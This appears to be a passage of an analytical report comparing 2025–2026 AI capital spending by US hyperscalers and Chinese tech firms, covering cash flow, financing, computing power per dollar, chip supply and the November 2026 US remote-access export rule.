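In 2025 the four US companies had more revenue than the three listed Chinese companies and spent a larger share of it on capex. Their revenue was about $1.63 trillion, 6.2 times the Chinese companies' roughly RMB 1.9 trillion. They spent 25% of it on capex, compared with 11% for the Chinese companies, a share about 2.2 times as large. Together, these differences made their capex about 13.7 times that of the Chinese companies, excluding ByteDance.

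By the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital expenditure as a share of revenue had caught up with Amazon's, from under 7% a year earlier. Tencent now spends less than the US companies mainly because it is smaller. Alibaba still has room to raise its share. Much of its revenue comes from low-margin retail, which makes a high share difficult to sustain, but Amazon has the same handicap and its share is twice Alibaba's.

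### Paying for it

Until recently, all the listed companies generated enough cash from their businesses to pay for their data centres, but in the third quarter of 2026 most did not.

Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, its second negative quarter in a row. Rijo traces part of that to a $21.2 billion year-over-year swing in working capital (money tied up in things like inventory and unpaid bills). Without that swing, free cash flow would have been positive despite the record capex. Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. Microsoft's is still positive, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in July that the company expected it to stay positive through fiscal 2027 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

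EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reported a cash outflow of RMB 34.5 billion (about $5 billion) for Alibaba, up from RMB 21.8 billion a year earlier. Tencent's outflow of about $10 billion was larger than Alphabet's, although Alphabet spent more than four times as much on capex. Prepayments account for all of Tencent's outflow, so it is less informative about the company's finances than its size suggests.

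The US companies have better access to outside money. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in one quarter and bought back no stock. Those sales raised about twice the combined capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the same quarter. Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support investment. Microsoft is under so little financial pressure that it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the September quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1* results.

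Alibaba has raised smaller amounts. In September 2025 it sold about $3.2 billion of convertible notes, bonds that holders can exchange for shares, and set aside most of the proceeds for cloud infrastructure.

ByteDance is the Chinese company most able to borrow on the scale of the US hyperscalers. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reported that banks had offered enough for the company to expand the loan from a planned $20 billion to $29.6 billion. ByteDance had not signed it by early September. The loan would be worth almost exactly RMB 200 billion, which equals the low estimate of ByteDance's 2026 budget.

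The size of ByteDance's loan is weak evidence that the $70 billion budget is right rather than the $30 billion one. ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to three people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that pace it earns about $40 billion a year, enough to cover a $30 billion budget but far short of $70 billion, so it would have more reason to borrow this much with the larger budget. But the loan's stated use is general corporate purposes, and profitable companies often borrow when banks are eager to lend.

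Lack of cash did not hold back Chinese spending in 2024. Tencent spent RMB 168.1 billion on share buybacks, dividends and net debt repayments that year, more than double its capex. The Jinduan Research Institute, a Chinese commentary outlet, made this point in an article that Jeffrey Ding summarised in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, and concluded that US export controls were mostly an excuse. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a company that can't get the chips it wants will have cash left over, and it is normal to return that cash to shareholders. Tencent's sharp increase in spending in 2026 also fits badly with the idea that its managers were simply unwilling to invest.

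### Testing published comparisons

Jinduan's article, one of the starker published comparisons, put five-year capex at RMB 5.36 trillion for the four US companies and RMB 630 billion for seven Chinese internet companies, a ratio of 8.5. By its figures, the ratio rose from 6 in 2020 to 10 in 2024.

The seven companies are Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, JD.com, Kuaishou, Meituan and NetEase. The list includes food delivery and video game companies but leaves out ByteDance, which was probably the largest or second-largest spender in 2024. Ding found the omission odd. A ratio of 10 implies the seven spent about RMB 176 billion in 2024. Adding RMB 80 billion for ByteDance lowers the ratio to about 7, close to the 7.4 in the table above. The widening of the gap since 2020 is harder to check because ByteDance's earlier spending is unknown.

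According to Crowdfund Insider, Moody's *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026) says leading Chinese technology companies spent $65 billion in 2025 and will spend about $140 billion in 2026, while six US hyperscalers will spend more than $785 billion. The article describes the US total as "roughly six times" the Chinese total, though these figures give a ratio of about 5.6.

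Both Chinese figures are close to the total that assumes high ByteDance spending, and Moody's cites the Bloomberg report that ByteDance could spend up to $70 billion. The US total includes two companies besides Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, probably Oracle and CoreWeave. Removing them lowers the ratio of US to Chinese spending to about 5.2. Replacing ByteDance's $70 billion with $30 billion then raises it to 7.3. Moody's estimate is therefore sound if ByteDance spends $70 billion, but it is best treated as near the bottom of the plausible range.

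The agency expects Chinese capex to rise 18% in 2027, to $165 billion, and US capex to rise about 27%, to nearly $1 trillion. The ratio of US to Chinese capex would then rise again, to about 6, so the narrowing in 2026 would last only one year.

### Spenders outside the eight

An eight-company comparison leaves out a lot of spending on both sides. The largest American omissions are Oracle, which builds data centres for AI developers, and specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which rent out accelerators. Moody's six-company total for 2026 is about $55 billion higher than the four US companies' plans, which suggests that two such firms add about that much. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, also builds its own data centres.

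The main omissions in China are state-owned telecom operators. China Mobile plans to put RMB 100 billion into computing in 2027, a fifth of its total investment and procurement, according to 财新网's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026). That is about $15 billion, more than Alibaba's entire capex in 2024, though some of it may not be capex because the total includes procurement. China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei and many local governments also build data centres.

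Adding $55 billion to the US side and China Mobile's $15 billion to the Chinese side lowers the 2026 ratio of US to Chinese spending only from 7.2 to 6.8 in the low case, and from 5.1 to 5.0 in the high case. Counting Chinese state spending more fully would lower the ratio further, but it would take roughly another $40 billion a year to bring the low case down to 5.

Wider totals also make it easier to count the same computing power twice. For example, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing from companies including Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceXAI, according to Herrera. Those suppliers will use the money to pay for data centres already counted in their capex, so a comparison should include either Anthropic's commitments or the suppliers' capex.

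## How much computing power the money buys

To turn a capex figure into computing power, take the part that a company spends on accelerators and divide by what performance costs:

computing power added = capex × share spent on accelerators ÷ price per unit of performance

The result covers only hardware the company owns. Rented capacity has to go in separately, because it was someone else's purchase.

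### A worked example

Complete systems are easier to compare than single chips because their prices include the networking and ordinary processors that accelerators need. The obvious pair to compare in 2025 was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, with 72 GPUs, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with 384 Ascend 910C chips. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated their peak performance and power use, and the Financial Times reported approximate prices. Performance is in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of calculations per second, at the 16-bit precision common in training.

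Suppose an American and a Chinese company each spend $10 billion on capex, with 60% of it going to these systems, roughly the share Alphabet spends on servers.

| | US buyer, Nvidia | Chinese buyer, Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Price per system | $3 million | $8.2 million |
| Peak performance per system | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops |
| Price per petaflop | $16,700 | $27,300 |
| Systems bought with $6 billion | 2,000 | 732 |
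| Computing power added | 360,000 petaflops | 220,000 petaflops |
| Power needed | 290 megawatts | 410 megawatts |

American buyers get about 1.6 times as much computing power as Chinese buyers for the same money. In 2025 the four US companies spent six to eight times as much as the four Chinese ones, so at these prices they added 10 to 13 times as much computing power.

That range assumes American companies bought only from Nvidia and Chinese companies only from Huawei. But Alphabet and Amazon design many of their own accelerators and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, so the real gap could be wider. Chinese companies also bought some Nvidia chips, which narrows it.

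The price of useful performance is the input that matters most, because it could plausibly vary by a factor of 2.5. A Chinese company that gets Nvidia chips at American prices pays no premium. If it buys from Huawei, and its software uses only two thirds as much of the hardware's peak as an American rival's, it pays about 2.5 times as much for the same useful performance. Companies rarely publish their prices or how much of the peak they use. The uncertainty about ByteDance's budget changes the Chinese total for 2025 by a factor of only about 1.3. Raising the accelerator share from 40% to 75% changes the result by a factor of 1.9, but it changes the ratio between the countries only if their shares differ.

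### When prices rise

Higher component prices increase capex without adding any capacity, and both Alibaba and Tencent pointed to high prices in November 2026.

Neither company said how much prices had risen, but Chinese trade data give a rough idea. The value of China's chip imports rose 58% in the first seven months of 2026, while the volume rose about 8%, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. The average imported chip therefore cost about 46% more in dollars, and perhaps 40% more in renminbi. Part of that increase probably reflects a shift towards better chips. The figures also cover every kind of chip, including those in phones and cars.

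Alibaba's capex rose 60% in the September quarter. If prices had risen 40% for 60% of its spending and stayed flat for the rest, it would have bought about 29% more equipment. The same adjustment reduces Tencent's increase from sixfold to about fivefold, so higher prices account for little of Tencent's increase.

Chinese and American companies pay the same world prices for memory, so price rises distort the growth rates of their spending much more than they distort the ratio between the two countries' spending.

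Efficiency improvements have the opposite effect. Tencent's Martin Lau told analysts that computing efficiency in training and running models was doubling every year, Yicai Global reported. At that rate, a server bought in 2026 would do more work in 2028 than it does now, a gain that capex figures don't measure.

### Which chips Chinese companies can get

The US government bans sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China but allows some weaker ones under licence. A January 2026 rule lets the Commerce Department approve sales case by case if a chip falls below set limits on performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, qualifies. The chips in the NVL72 have nearly twice the permitted performance.

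The licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American users. They also require the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The cap is generous while Americans are still buying the H200, but it stops growing once they move on to newer chips. A licence doesn't guarantee a sale, because Beijing has at times discouraged companies from buying American chips.

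The H200 has only about a quarter more peak performance than Huawei's 910C, but Huawei has struggled to make enough chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That same month, SemiAnalysis said it expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to accelerators. It estimated that China's main supplier could make enough of this memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

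At the system price in the table, 600,000 chips would cost about $13 billion, or RMB 86 billion. That is about a tenth of what the four Chinese companies are on course to spend in 2026. Huawei has since introduced newer chips, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, most of the money must be going to other chip suppliers or to things other than accelerators.

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has been shipping systems based on its Zhenwu M890 chip since August 2026. The M890's successor, the V900, should enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027 with three times the performance, and large V900 clusters should follow in the second quarter, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Chinese developers had usually trained models on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference (running finished models for users).

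Eddie Wu expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He also expects T-Head's chips to fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. That seems optimistic, since the V900 clusters aren't due at commercial scale until the following quarter. Alibaba is preparing to list T-Head on the stock market, which gives it a reason to present the chips favourably. If the plan works, Alibaba will stop paying another chip designer's margin, and each renminbi of its capex will buy more computing power.

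Tencent has no comparable unit and depends on outside suppliers. 东方财富网's investor commentary *腾讯：利润罕见 “倒车”，AI 这笔学费要交到几时？* forecasts that supplies from Enflame, a Chinese chip designer, and Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip business, will increase in 2027.

### Chips rented abroad

When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the owner of the data centre records the capex and the Chinese company records only an operating expense. If the owner is Microsoft or Amazon, buying the chips adds to the US hyperscalers' capex.

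Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is about a fifth of what the four Chinese companies spent on capex in 2025. However, the deals may cover several years, and nobody has published how much of the hardware served Chinese tenants.

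Rent and capex can't simply be added together, because a year's rent covers only part of a machine's life. Wu expects AI hardware to pay for itself within three years, 饶 reported. If companies that rent out hardware expect the same, RMB 1 of annual rent buys the use of up to RMB 3 of hardware.

Rented computing power is too large to ignore, based on a rough estimate from Tencent's accounts. According to the investor commentary, Tencent's research and development costs other than pay were RMB 15.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up by nearly RMB 5 billion in three months, and most of the increase came from rented computing power and depreciation. If all of the increase were rent, it would come to RMB 20 billion a year, enough to rent up to RMB 60 billion worth of hardware. RMB 60 billion is nearly 75% of the capex Tencent incurred that quarter.

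### The remote access rule

This kind of rental was legal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. For a time, Chinese companies could also place their own chips in foreign data centres. BIS had already stopped this before November 2026 with guidance that extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies' sites abroad, but the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

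BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". Linked data centres count as one.
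- A data centre that already provides that much has 90 days to get a licence, which runs to 17 February 2027. Without one it may "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports.

Any serious training cluster is far above the threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or a little over four of the Nvidia systems in the table, which together cost about $12.5 million in 2025.

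The rule does exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). ByteDance probably benefits most, since TikTok depends on such a system. The rule also makes it harder for foundries, which make chips for other companies, to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. That could slow some of the domestic alternatives, depending on where each designer has its chips made.

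Tencent described the likely effects two days after the release. Lau said that less advanced computing power was now available abroad, whether Tencent rented it or built it, and that its next model might take longer to appear. He thought domestic chips were fully capable of running finished models. James Mitchell said the cloud business had suffered no harm so far, according to 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*. But only two days had passed, and companies have good reason to reassure their investors. Lau's warning about the next model is more credible because Tencent had nothing to gain from it.

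Alibaba's Wu cut his forecast for cloud revenue growth in the next fiscal year from 50% to between 30% and 45%, citing the new controls and uncertain supply. Alibaba's cloud revenue is running at about RMB 244 billion a year, so the cut lowers expected revenue for that year by roughly RMB 12 billion to RMB 49 billion.

### A check against electricity

Data centre capacity provides a check that doesn't depend on financial accounts. The International Energy Agency puts it at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of 1.9. The estimated ratio for new computing power is far higher, at 10 to 13.

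Most of the difference comes from what each number measures. The agency counts capacity built over decades in all data centres, including those that run banks, websites and government offices, while the worked example covers one year of AI hardware at eight companies. Huawei's system also needs about 2.3 times as much electricity per petaflop as Nvidia's, so a gigawatt in China supports less computing. If every American data centre held Nvidia's system and every Chinese one held Huawei's, the American lead in computing power would be 4.3 to 1.

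If accelerators took 60% of capex, the four US companies' spending in 2025 would have bought Nvidia systems that need about 12 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the American stock. This looks too high for one year, even though some of the hardware went abroad and some was still waiting for power, so the true accelerator share was probably below 60%. The same calculation for the Chinese companies gives 2 to 3 gigawatts, which is more plausible.

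Before the rule, Alibaba alone was aiming for 20 gigawatts of data centres in the long term. That would equal about 70% of China's data-centre capacity in 2025, though some of Alibaba's would have been overseas. Wu now says he may lower the target.

### Why Chinese companies spend less

People who study the gap usually attribute it to restricted chip supply, customers who won't pay much, or models that need less computing. These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different forecasts. If supply is the problem, spending should jump whenever chips become available.

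Tencent's record fits the supply explanation well. Its capex fell in the third quarter of 2025 while its cloud customers were short of GPUs. A year later, its cloud revenue growth rose to about 35%, from a little over 20% the quarter before. In its results announcement, Tencent attributed the acceleration partly to giving customers more computing power, so the demand had apparently existed already. Wu's hint of a smaller investment plan, so soon after the remote access rule, is also consistent with the supply explanation.

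The best objection to blaming the chip shortage for low spending is that scarcity also raises prices, so a company that gets fewer chips may spend more in total. A shortage therefore explains low computing power better than it explains low spending. The four companies also roughly doubled their capex in 2026 while most of the controls were still in place. Alibaba's free cash flow was already negative, so it may have welcomed a reason to cut spending.

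The case for weak demand starts with China's share of global cloud sales, which was about a tenth according to Reuters' 2025 commentary *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Analysts expected Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses to bring in over $100 billion each that year, against $21 billion for Alibaba's. Price wars weakened the market further. Alibaba, for example, had cut the price of one Qwen model by 97%.

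Some of this usage earns little. Users of Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, consume more than 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day, and 郑 reports annualised revenue of just over $500 million. That is about 1.4 cents per million tokens, compared with the average price of $5.63 that Reuters gave for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many WorkBuddy users pay nothing and an AI agent may process the same text repeatedly at a steep discount, but these factors are unlikely to explain all of a gap of several hundred times.

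Business demand looks much stronger than it did when Reuters published its commentary. Analysts then expected Alibaba's cloud margin to reach 9.2% in 2027. It was already 14.5% in the September quarter of 2026, though Alibaba has reorganised its divisions since that forecast, and revenue from outside customers rose 64%. Consumer products and model development, however, lost RMB 10.5 billion on revenue of RMB 4.4 billion. Although weak demand explains low spending up to 2024 well, it is therefore a poor explanation for 2026, at least in the cloud.

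BOFIT reports that Chinese developers have focused on efficient computation and accepted some loss of accuracy to cut costs. It also cites a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. Such a short lag on a fraction of the spending suggests that Chinese developers get more out of each chip.

But efficiency doesn't seem to have reduced how much computing Chinese companies want. Daily token use in China rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to BOFIT, and capex rose too. Their frugality looks more like a response to scarce chips than a separate reason to buy fewer of them. Followers also have an easier job because they can copy methods that others paid to discover.

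Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, so a seven-month lag corresponds to training runs 2.2 to 2.6 times smaller. This is much less than the tenfold gap in new hardware, but companies don't use all their hardware for one training run. American companies also run models for far more paying customers, so a Chinese company can stay fairly close to the frontier by giving a larger share of its chips to training. Tencent's warning about its next model suggests that staying close will be harder without rented chips.
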